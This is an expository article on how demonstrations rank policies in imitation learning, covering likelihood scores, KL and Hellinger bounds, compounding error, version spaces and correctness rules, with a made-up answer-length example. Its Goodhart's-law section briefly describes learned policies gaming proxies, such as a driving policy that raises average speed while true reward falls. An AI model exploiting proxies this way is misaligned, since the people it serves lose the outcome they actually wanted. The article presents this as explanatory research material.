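# How a finite set of demonstrations ranks policies: imitation, consistency and inferred rewards

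## What does it mean to say that demonstrations rank policies?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recorded examples of someone else acting. Engineers use it where showing the wanted behaviour is easier than specifying it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem is distinctive because the learner never sees the reward, the number that measures how well it did. It sees only what the demonstrator did. The learner must still settle on one way of acting, and in doing so it ranks some ways of acting above others, even if no one writes the ranking down.

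### Policies, demonstrations and returns

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation, or *state*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot's policy is a list of three yes-or-no entries for whether to clean each room. This policy is deterministic, since every probability in it is 0 or 1. A robot that picked its rooms by rolling a die would have a stochastic policy. A *reward function* assigns a number to what the robot does. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 3, a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen gets a reward of 4.

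A *demonstration* is a recorded state together with the action, or sequence of actions, that a person or system (the *demonstrator*) took. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes a data set of $N$ demonstrations as $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, u_i)\}_{i=1}^N$, where $u_i$ is the action taken in state $x_i$. In the other common format, each record is a whole trajectory (states and actions in order) plus a context such as a task description, and neither format includes a grade.

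Most tasks take many steps, and early actions affect which states come later. The *return* of a trajectory is therefore a sum of rewards, with a reward received $t$ steps from the start multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy's *expected return* is its return averaged over the randomness in the policy and its environment. Its *true value* is how well it performs by the standard someone cares about, and the learner does not observe this value.

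It helps to separate where a policy goes from what one gets for going there. The *occupancy measure* handles the first half: it is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$, at step $t$, is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Later steps count for less, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ scales the result so that the entries for all pairs sum to 1. (Some authors leave that factor out, which changes the scale and no ranking.)

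Suppose a robot starts on its charging dock, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and once it moves to the kitchen it stays there and cleans. If it leaves at the first step, its occupancy measure is 0.1 for the pair "dock, leave" and 0.9 for the pair "kitchen, clean". If it tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to leave, the total is about 0.18 for the dock and 0.82 for cleaning. If it never leaves, the value for cleaning is 0. The coin-tossing robot has very different action probabilities at the dock from the robot that leaves at the first step, but a similar occupancy measure, so the two policies can look far apart or close together depending on which we compare.

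Expected return, on the same scale, is then the average reward under the occupancy measure:

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

With a reward of 1 for cleaning and 0 for everything else, the three robots score 0.9, about 0.82 and 0. The formula also shows that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function of this kind. This is one reason *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can describe imitation as matching the learner's occupancy measure to the demonstrator's.

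### Orderings, ties and gaps

A *policy ordering* is a relation that holds between policies X and Y when X ranks at least as high as Y. The other comparisons follow from this one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out for preferences in general. If X ranks at least as high as Y but not the reverse, X is strictly better. If each ranks at least as high as the other, they tie. If neither does, the ordering does not rank the pair.

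An ordering of policies can take three forms here. A strict total ordering ranks one policy above the other in every pair. An ordering with ties, or total preorder, also compares every pair but allows two policies to rank equally. A partial ordering leaves some pairs uncompared.

A gap in a ranking, where two policies are not compared, is different from a tie, where they are ranked as equal. Suppose we know only that the cleaning robot does better whenever it cleans an extra room, not how much each room is worth. Then cleaning the attic and the bedroom is better than cleaning the attic alone, but cleaning only the kitchen is unranked against both. If "unranked" meant "equal", cleaning only the kitchen would be equal to both of the other policies, so they would have to be equal to each other, but we know that one is better.

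Any method that gives each policy a single number orders all policies, because any two numbers can be compared. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) bases its account of objectives on this fact and defines an objective as whatever induces a total preorder over policies, meaning a ranking that covers every pair and allows ties. This is awkward for a learner with demonstrations, because adopting a numerical score ranks every policy, including those on which the demonstrations have no bearing.

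The whole ordering of policies matters even though the learner will use only one policy in the end. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate this with a small grid world that contains a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best policy, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stands at the start for ever, and anyone who sets the task would care about the difference. Dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones helps a little, but it discards the differences within each class. Training also often stops short of the best policy. Subramani and colleagues point out that in such cases the ordering of policies below the best one gives the learner a useful signal.

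### A running example

In a made-up example, a demonstrator answers the same question ten times, choosing each time between answer A, which is 100 words long, and answer B, which is 200. The demonstrator gives A four times and B six times. The learner can also give answer C, which is 1,000 words of padding and was never available to the demonstrator. The true values are 0.8 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

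Here are four policies that the learner might adopt.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Leak | 0.396 | 0.594 | 0.01 | 0.911 |
| AllB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AllC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

There is only one state and one step, so each policy's occupancy measure is its row of probabilities, and its true value is the average of the answers' values weighted by those probabilities. Match reproduces the demonstrator's frequencies exactly, so its value is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92, the same as the average value of the demonstrator's ten answers. Leak does the same except that it gives the padded answer one time in a hundred, which lowers its value by about 0.009. AllB does better than the demonstrator because it always gives the better of the two demonstrated answers.

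True value therefore ranks AllB first, then Match, then Leak, then AllC, with no ties or gaps. The learner has the ten records and the list of answers it could give, but not the last column.

### Why the examples fix no ordering by themselves

If padding had been worth more than B, the ten records would still be the same four As and six Bs, since the demonstrator could not have given C in either case. But AllC would move from the bottom of the ordering to the top. A procedure that takes only the records as input must return the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. In general, demonstrations contain no information about how an action that nobody took would have turned out. The records alone also don't show whether the demonstrator considered that action and rejected it or never had the chance to take it.

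Demonstrations alone also do little to rank the actions that do appear. B appears more often than A, which implies that B is the better answer if the demonstrator tends to pick better answers more often. If the demonstrator chose by coin toss, the difference in frequency is no evidence that B is better, and if the demonstrator preferred worse answers, it implies that A is better. Ten records of A and B are compatible with all three possibilities, so concluding that B is better requires an assumption about the demonstrator that the records don't supply.

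The ranking also has gaps at states that the demonstrations never reach. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) shows this precisely with a family of artificial problems. Each problem has many possible starting states, and in each one a hidden bit, set by a fair coin flip, determines which first action is right. The bits are independent, so if a starting state is missing from the data, the rest of the data carries no information about its bit. Whatever the learner does there, it will be wrong at least half the time on average. Rare states are the most likely to be missing. In a related construction, *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) shows that the chance of a state being absent from the data is at least one minus its expected number of appearances. A state with an expected count of 0.1 therefore has at least a 90% chance of being absent.

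A trained policy still acts in states where the demonstrations show no action. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation methods, warns that a policy fitted to demonstrations may make up actions in those states.

More data closes only some of these gaps. Enough demonstrations will eventually include the rare states, but the evidence about untaken actions and the demonstrator's motives may not improve. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that lead to exactly the same expert behaviour. This matters only when different policies would be best under the two functions. A common response is then to add assumptions until a single reward function remains, which makes the ranking depend partly on those assumptions.

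The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates incomplete orderings that have only one possible completion, usually found by learning more, from those that have several. Demonstrations produce a mixture of the two. In the running example, someone who knew the true values could settle every pair in only one way, but a learner with only the ten records could complete the ordering in several ways and would have no basis in the records for choosing among them.

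### Three ways to read a ranking from examples

Each method of ranking policies from demonstrations supplies the missing assumption differently. One method ranks policies by *imitation likelihood*, the probability that a policy assigns to the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated states, and assumes that policies are better the more they resemble the demonstrator. Another ranks them by *consistency*, or whether they agree with every example, which may mean that a policy takes only demonstrated actions or that it could have produced all the examples. A third infers a reward function from the demonstrations, given an assumption about how reward produces behaviour (a *behaviour model*), and ranks policies by their expected return under that function.

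*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes two primary approaches to imitation learning. *Behaviour cloning*, which corresponds to likelihood, fits a policy to the demonstrated actions by supervised learning, or training on examples with known answers. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which corresponds to inferred reward, first recovers a reward function. Consistency is the more modest reading because it requires only that a policy agree with the demonstrations, without grading that agreement.

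### Goodhart's law and the Goodhart profile

A learner usually does more than rank the policies it already has. It also searches for ones that rank higher, which changes what we should require of a score. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later put *Goodhart's law* in its familiar general form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) illustrates the law with exams. By default, students who know more score higher, but if the incentive to score well is strong enough, some will cheat and raise their marks without learning more.

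A *proxy* is a score that stands in for true value. Laidlaw and colleagues consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy. In their traffic example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes, and the two are correlated among ordinary human drivers. When the researchers trained a policy to increase average speed, it no longer drove as ordinary drivers do, the correlation broke down, and the true reward fell below what the base policy had achieved.

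*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a learner tries to raise a score, for example by acting less randomly, training for longer or choosing from more candidates. A proxy's *Goodhart profile* plots true value against optimisation pressure on the proxy. In the best-known profile, true value rises to a peak and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing, but other shapes occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on the error, the discrepancy between proxy and goal. If extreme errors are common compared with extreme values of the goal, a very high proxy score is more likely to be due to error.

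Optimising an imperfect proxy can still be worthwhile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that some proxies improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, even where unlimited optimisation ends in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true performance, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

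Karwowski and colleagues counted how often the downturn appears in small simulated worlds (grids, trees and random transition tables). They drew pairs of reward functions and blended each pair in varying proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then trained policies on the proxies under increasing pressure. True value ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points. That percentage depends on the worlds they used and how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the downturn would occur with a reward inferred from demonstrations. But it does show that the downturn is common even in worlds far too simple to contain anything like cheating.

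## How does imitation likelihood rank policies?

To find a policy's imitation likelihood, multiply together the probabilities that it gives to the recorded actions. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying many small numbers, and it leaves the ranking unchanged because a larger product has a larger logarithm. For $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i,a_i)$, the score is therefore

$$L(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

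The score is never positive, and it is zero only for a policy that gives every recorded action probability 1. *Physical AI* describes behaviour cloning of a probabilistic policy as minimising the average of this score with its sign reversed, which is called the *log-loss*. Language models learn from text in the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one).

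### The divergence behind the score

Take a single state, and let $\hat p(a)$ be the fraction of its $N$ records in which the demonstrator took action $a$. If we group identical records, the score becomes $N\sum_a \hat p(a)\log\pi(a)$, which we can rewrite as

$$L(\pi)=N\sum_a \hat p(a)\log\hat p(a)\;-\;N\sum_a \hat p(a)\log\frac{\hat p(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Only the sum on the right depends on the policy. Without the factor $N$, that sum is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* of the policy from the observed frequencies, written $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\pi)$. A policy therefore ranks higher exactly when its KL divergence is smaller. If the records come from several states, a policy ranks higher exactly when its average divergence is smaller, with each state weighted by its share of the records.

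In the running example, the part of the score that all policies share is 10 × (0.4 log 0.4 + 0.6 log 0.6) = −6.73, using natural logarithms. Leak's probabilities for A and B are 0.99 times Match's, so its divergence is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Over ten records, this lowers Leak's score by 0.10.

| Policy | KL divergence from the records | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0 | −6.73 | 0.92 |
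| Leak | 0.01 | −6.83 | 0.911 |
| AllB | infinite | −∞ | 1 |
| AllC | infinite | −∞ | 0 |

Likelihood puts Match and Leak in the right order. But it ties AllB, the best of the four policies, with AllC, the worst.

### The top and the bottom of the ordering

The observed frequencies are always at the top. For any positive number $x$, $\log x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. Applying this to $x=\pi(a)/\hat p(a)$ for each demonstrated action gives

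$$-\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a\hat p(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat p(a)}\le\sum_a\big(\pi(a)-\hat p(a)\big)\le 0,$$

and both steps are equalities only if $\pi$ and $\hat p$ are the same. So no policy can outrank an exact copy of the record, however good it is.

The score also depends only on how a policy acts in the demonstrated states. Two policies that act the same way in those states get the same score, even if one of them does something disastrous everywhere else. Within a demonstrated state, the score depends on how much probability the policy gives to the recorded actions, but not on how it divides the rest among other actions.

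A policy's score falls only a little if it adds an action that the demonstrator never took, but it can fall by any amount if the policy omits one that the demonstrator did take. Consider a policy that gives the padded answer half the time and otherwise copies the demonstrator. It scores −13.66 and has a true value of 0.46. A policy that gives B 99 times in 100 and A once has a true value of 0.998, but it scores only −18.48, because four of the ten records are As and each contributes log 0.01. As the probability of A falls to zero, the score falls without limit, and every policy that omits even one recorded action scores minus infinity.

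Nearly all deterministic policies can tie under imitation likelihood. Suppose the demonstrations cover 20 states with two available actions each, and the demonstrator always chooses the same action in a given state. Of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies for these states, the one that matches the demonstrator has a log-likelihood of zero. The other 1,048,575 tie at minus infinity, whether they differ from the demonstrator in one state or all 20.

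Neural networks usually give every action at least a tiny probability, which breaks the ties but doesn't make the order much more meaningful. An almost-AllC policy that gives A and B a probability of one in a million each scores about −138. An almost-AllB policy that gives A the same probability scores about −55, which correctly ranks it higher. But if the almost-AllB policy gives A a probability of $10^{-30}$ instead, its score drops to −276 and the order reverses, although nobody could tell the two versions apart by watching them.

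The ordering is much more informative near the top, because a policy that acts almost like the demonstrator must earn almost the same average reward if rewards are bounded. For example, *Pinsker's inequality*, which limits how far two probability distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, implies that any policy scoring at least as high as Leak has a true value within about 0.07 of Match's. By contrast, a policy with a score of minus infinity can have any true value from 0 to 1.

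Even near the top, though, the score measures distance from the demonstrator, not whether the difference is an improvement. A policy that gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 scores −6.96, below Leak, but its true value of 0.94 is higher than Match's.

### Errors that compound with the length of the task

A finite set of records only approximates the demonstrator's habits. If a demonstrator takes some action 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten records won't include it, and the highest-ranked policy then never takes it. In practice, a learner chooses from a *policy class*, a set of candidate policies such as those that a particular neural network can represent. It adopts the candidate with the highest likelihood, though that candidate may not resemble the demonstrator on new data.

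Small errors in imitation can grow over a long task, because each action affects which states come next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the added loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If a learner disagrees with the demonstrator with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, and each of $T$ steps incurs a loss between 0 and 1, then the learner's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this quadratic growth occurs in some problems, so no proof can rule it out for every learner with that error rate.

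*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why loss can grow with the square of the task's length, using a learner that can't recover from a mistake. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ per step, its first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it loses every step from then on. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it loses 4.9 steps on average in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

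Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. This teaches the learner what to do after its own mistakes. The excess loss on the task is then roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the excess loss grows only in proportion to the task length $T$. But DAgger needs a demonstrator who can label new states, so it can't be used with only a fixed set of recordings.

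### A bound that does not depend on length

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that learning from recordings alone is often not inherently worse for long tasks, provided that the learner minimises the log-loss. The earlier results had suggested for more than a decade that it was. Their analysis starts from the probability of a whole trajectory, which is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest imitation likelihood also makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

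They measure the distance between the learner and the demonstrator by the *squared Hellinger distance* between their distributions over trajectories:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

This distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions that share no trajectory. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when a policy omits an action. In the running example, where an answer is a whole trajectory, the distance from Match is 0.01 for Leak, 0.45 for AllB and 2 for AllC. It therefore separates the two policies that are tied under likelihood.

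Suppose the learner has $n$ independent trajectories and a finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the demonstrator's policy. Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest likelihood satisfies

$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The length of the task, or *horizon* $H$, does not appear. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $4R$ times this distance. They combine the two results into a bound of $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With a thousand candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and a maximum total reward of 1, the shortfall is at most 0.085 with 95% probability,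 for ten steps or ten thousand.

The compounding disappears because the proof counts trajectories with at least one disagreement instead of counting disagreements step by step. A trajectory with no disagreement loses no reward, and any other loses at most $R$. The count is the same whether the learner or the demonstrator is acting, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. The older argument combined two worst cases that do not occur together here. If each bad trajectory contains one error, that error can ruin the steps that follow, but the limit on bad trajectories keeps the error rate per step low. The rate can be higher if errors cluster in the same few trajectories, but then only those trajectories lose reward.

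The shortfall can still depend on the horizon through $R$ or the size of the policy class. The total reward may grow with the number of steps, as when a robot earns a point for every second it stays upright. The policy class may also grow if the learner fits a separate rule for each step instead of one rule for all steps. For a deterministic demonstrator, the shortfall scales as follows, where $\Pi_h$ is the set of candidate rules for a single step.

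| Total reward | One rule shared across steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within a fixed range $R$ | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ |
| Grows with length ($R=H$) | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ |

The old quadratic growth remains in the bottom right corner. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that it is unavoidable for lookup-table policies. Most imitation learners today use networks that share their parameters across steps, so the left-hand column is usually the relevant one. In that column's settings, Foster and colleagues show that even a learner that can query the demonstrator can't do better for every policy class. Queries can still help with particular classes, including those with a separate rule for each step.

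Stochastic demonstrators, like the one in the running example, are harder to copy because the shortfall has a term that shrinks only as $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices affect the return. For the ten answers, $\sigma$ is about 0.1 because A and B are nearly equal in value, and it would be zero if they were exactly equal. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, the horizon still doesn't matter. If the total reward grows with the horizon, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even for a shared rule. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in the worst case.

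Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The researchers trained networks to imitate a simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game BeamRider, scaling rewards so that the total did not grow with task length. The shortfall did not noticeably increase with length in either case. It did grow with length in a task that required closing a sequence of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrator, because producing longer sequences required a more complex network, and the theory allows for more error when the policy class must be larger.

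The bound is therefore useful only if the policy class is small enough to learn from the available data but large enough to contain the demonstrator. If the reward is simple but the demonstrator's behaviour is complicated, $\log|\Pi|$ may be so large that the bound is of little use.

### When the policy class does not contain the demonstrator

A small network trained to copy a large one may be unable to represent its behaviour exactly, and a robot may lack information that its human demonstrator had. Rohatgi and colleagues studied such cases. One failure follows from the tie at the bottom of the ordering. Suppose the learner in the running example could choose only between AllB and a policy that gives the padded answer nine times in ten and otherwise copies the demonstrator. AllB omits A, so it scores minus infinity. Maximizing likelihood would therefore select the padding policy, which scores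 −29.76 and has a true value of 0.092.

Keeping probabilities away from zero prevents this failure, but likelihood can still select a policy much farther from the demonstrator than the best available one. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed problems in which the best policy is at a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, while the one that likelihood selects is at a distance of order $\varepsilon^2H$. They also proved that no method that fits one step at a time can avoid this factor of $H$ in general, although their proof uses a problem in which the best policy's error is exponentially small. An estimator that compares pairs of policies over whole trajectories avoids the factor, but it takes too much computation for large policy classes.

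Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the factor of $H$ comes from measuring error by Hellinger distance. Log-loss training minimises KL divergence, and the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences is exactly the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the demonstrator's histories. Measured by KL divergence, the selected policy's error is close to the smallest possible in the class, plus a term that grows with $H$ but shrinks as data accumulate. It is better for $H$ to increase this term than to increase the error from an inadequate policy class, which more data can't reduce.

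Both results can be true, because squared Hellinger distance is never larger than KL divergence and can be much smaller. A policy class may contain a policy that is very close to the demonstrator in Hellinger distance but far away in KL divergence. Being nearly as good as the best policy in KL divergence can then be a weak guarantee. Xu and colleagues also assume a limit on how much less probable any policy in the class can make an action than the demonstrator does, which rules out omissions like AllB's.

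A model with a large KL divergence can still be useful. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) examines *coverage*, which is roughly whether a model gives good answers enough probability that a reasonable number of attempts will include one. In one experiment, models trained by next-token prediction had a large KL divergence but good coverage, and drawing several answers and keeping the best still worked well.

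### Noisy demonstrators and continuous actions

Foster and colleagues compare the learner with the demonstrator, including the demonstrator's mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how much data a learner needs to match the demonstrator without the mistakes. In their model, a random action replaces the intended one with probability $\eta$ at each of $H$ steps. Even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works, the number of trajectories it needs can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With 10% noise, going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies that factor by about 194. If the learner can ask the noisy demonstrator about the states the learner itself reaches, the number of trajectories it needs grows only polynomially with $H$.

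In one test, small language models had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each intermediate step. The teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote at random. Behaviour cloning learned nothing useful from this teacher, even after more than a million examples. A method that let the student write its own solutions and asked the teacher about each step reached perfect accuracy. With a teacher that made no errors, behaviour cloning learned faster than all the other methods. The noise in this test is severe, but the result shows that the recorded behaviour, which likelihood ranks highest, can be a poor target even when the intended behaviour is perfect.

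Continuous actions, such as the force that a motor applies, cause a different problem. A learner choosing from a finite list of actions can match a deterministic demonstrator exactly in most states, but with continuous actions it will nearly always be slightly off. Even two deterministic policies that differ only slightly have the largest possible Hellinger distance. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the guarantee then cannot be achieved and that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. In the paper's construction, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other.

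The exponential growth applies to smooth, deterministic policies and to those that add the same random noise in every state. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues reduced the error by giving policies more flexible randomness and having them commit to several actions at a time. They also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with length, so exponential growth is a worst case that some practical tasks avoid.

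## What ranking follows from agreement with the examples alone?

Consistency requires only that a policy agree with the examples, and its two senses rank the policies in the running example differently.

### Two senses of consistency

A policy *stays within* the examples if, in each demonstrated state, it takes only actions that the demonstrator took there. It *can reproduce* the examples if it gives every demonstrated action a nonzero probability.

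| Policy | Share of behaviour that was demonstrated | Stays within the examples | Can reproduce the examples | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 | yes | yes | 0.92 |
| Leak | 0.99 | no | yes | 0.911 |
| AllB | 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| AllC | 0 | no | no | 0 |

The share of demonstrated behaviour is a graded version of staying within the examples. It ties Match and AllB at the top, followed by Leak and then AllC. It fails to separate Match from AllB, but it puts no pair in the wrong order. This is partly luck, because every demonstrated action counts equally towards the share, however good it is. A policy that always gives A also has a share of 1 and so ranks above Leak, although its true value is only 0.8.

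A policy can reproduce the examples exactly when its likelihood is above zero, so this test, like likelihood, puts AllB in the same class as AllC. The test is also easy to pass. A policy that gives the padded answer 98% of the time, and A and B 1% of the time each, can reproduce all ten records, but its true value is 0.018.

New records from the same state can make it easier for a policy to stay within the examples and harder for it to reproduce them all. If the demonstrator had been able to give the padded answer and had done so once, AllC would stay within the examples, but Match could no longer reproduce them. Staying within the examples is the more natural requirement when any good answer will do, while being able to reproduce them makes sense if the goal is to simulate the demonstrator's whole range of behaviour. The second requirement also excludes every deterministic policy in the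 running example, because no such policy gives both A and B.

### Version spaces and the need for a tie-breaker

Neither test constrains what a policy does in a state with no records. Early machine learning researchers met the same problem when trying to learn general rules from examples. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes an algorithm that keeps every candidate rule consistent with the examples so far and eliminates a candidate when a new example contradicts it. The surviving candidates form the *version space*. Mitchell discussed the approach in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

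A version space ranks all candidates that match the demonstrations equally, even when they disagree about new situations. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no questions, every possible list of answers is a candidate, and the demonstrator has answered 20 of the questions. Then 1,024 candidates match the demonstrator's answers. For each of the other ten questions, 512 of these lists contain a yes and 512 contain a no, so even a vote among them ends in a tie.

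The learner therefore needs something besides the examples to break the tie. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* describes two options. One is to restrict the class of candidates, for instance to rules that join simple conditions with "and". The other is to allow any rule but prefer some to others, as decision-tree learners do when they favour smaller trees. A prior probability over rules is also such a preference. Restricting the class can easily leave the version space empty, because no remaining candidate fits what the person did.

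If every question has exactly one right answer, a learner choosing from a restricted class of rules can rely on agreement with the examples. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions agrees with all $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With 1,000 candidate rules and 200 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every rule that agrees with all the examples is right on at least 95% of questions, so it hardly matters which of them the learner picks. But this argument holds only if each example contradicts every rule that gives a different answer.

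### When several answers are correct

That condition fails if a question has several correct answers and each example shows only one of them. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* because a mathematics problem may have millions of valid solutions, but a student needs to write only one.

In the simplest version of their problem, a *correctness rule* says which answers to each question are correct. The learner does not know this rule, but knows that it belongs to a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rules. The demonstrator always answers correctly and may favour some correct answers over others in any way. The learner must then give one correct answer to each new question, and its value is the proportion of questions it answers correctly.

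Foster and colleagues' guarantee for likelihood required the demonstrator's policy to belong to a small class. Joshi and colleagues require only the correctness rule to belong to one, and they show that this is a weaker assumption when the demonstrator is always correct. Any class of policies can be turned into a class of rules that is no larger, by defining for each policy a rule that accepts whatever the policy might do. But a small class of rules does not guarantee a small class of policies, because a single rule that allows two answers is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators. For example, if the only candidate rule accepts every answer, the learner needs no demonstrations to answer correctly, but it cannot copy the demonstrator's habits if most questions never appear in the demonstrations.

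A rule is consistent with the demonstrations if it accepts every demonstrated answer. In the running example, suppose there are two candidate rules, a narrow one that accepts only A and B, and a wide one that also accepts C. Both fit all ten records. Under the narrow rule, Match and AllB have a value of 1, Leak has 0.99 and AllC has 0. These values equal the shares of demonstrated behaviour in the table above. Under the wide rule, all four policies tie at 1. Ranking policies by the share of their behaviour that was demonstrated therefore amounts to trusting the narrowest rule that fits.

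### Why maximum likelihood does not break the tie

Joshi and colleagues' smallest example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules. The strict rule accepts only 0, and the lenient rule accepts both. If the strict rule is the true one, every demonstration is 0. The lenient rule also accepts 0, so no number of demonstrations can eliminate it. A learner that adopts the lenient rule may answer 1 to a new question and be wrong.

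Choosing the policy with the highest likelihood doesn't solve this. Suppose the learner considers every policy that is always correct under at least one of the two rules. The policies with the highest likelihood answer 0 to every recorded question. Since likelihood depends only on the answers to recorded questions, one of these policies answers 1 to every unrecorded question.

Joshi and colleagues' first theorem shows that that policy can get almost every new question wrong. Suppose there are $m$ records and new questions are drawn uniformly from a pool of at least $m/\varepsilon$ questions, for any small $\varepsilon$. The records cover at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pool, and the policy is wrong on all the rest. With 1,000 records and a pool of 100,000 questions, its accuracy is at most 1%. More records would not rule out this kind of failure, because the theorem allows the pool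 to grow with them.

A policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood and is always right. The theorem therefore shows that likelihood can't be used to tell the perfect policy from the nearly useless one, but not that a learner must do badly. A neural network trained only on examples with the answer 0 would probably answer 0 to new questions too, but the reason would be how networks generalise rather than the likelihood score.

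The learner could also shrink the set of policies by considering only the *uniform policy* for each rule, which picks at random among the answers that the rule accepts. In the example with two rules, the strict rule's policy gives each record probability 1, while the lenient rule's policy gives it probability ½, so likelihood selects the strict rule. In general, likelihood now favors narrower rules because their policies spread probability over fewer answers.

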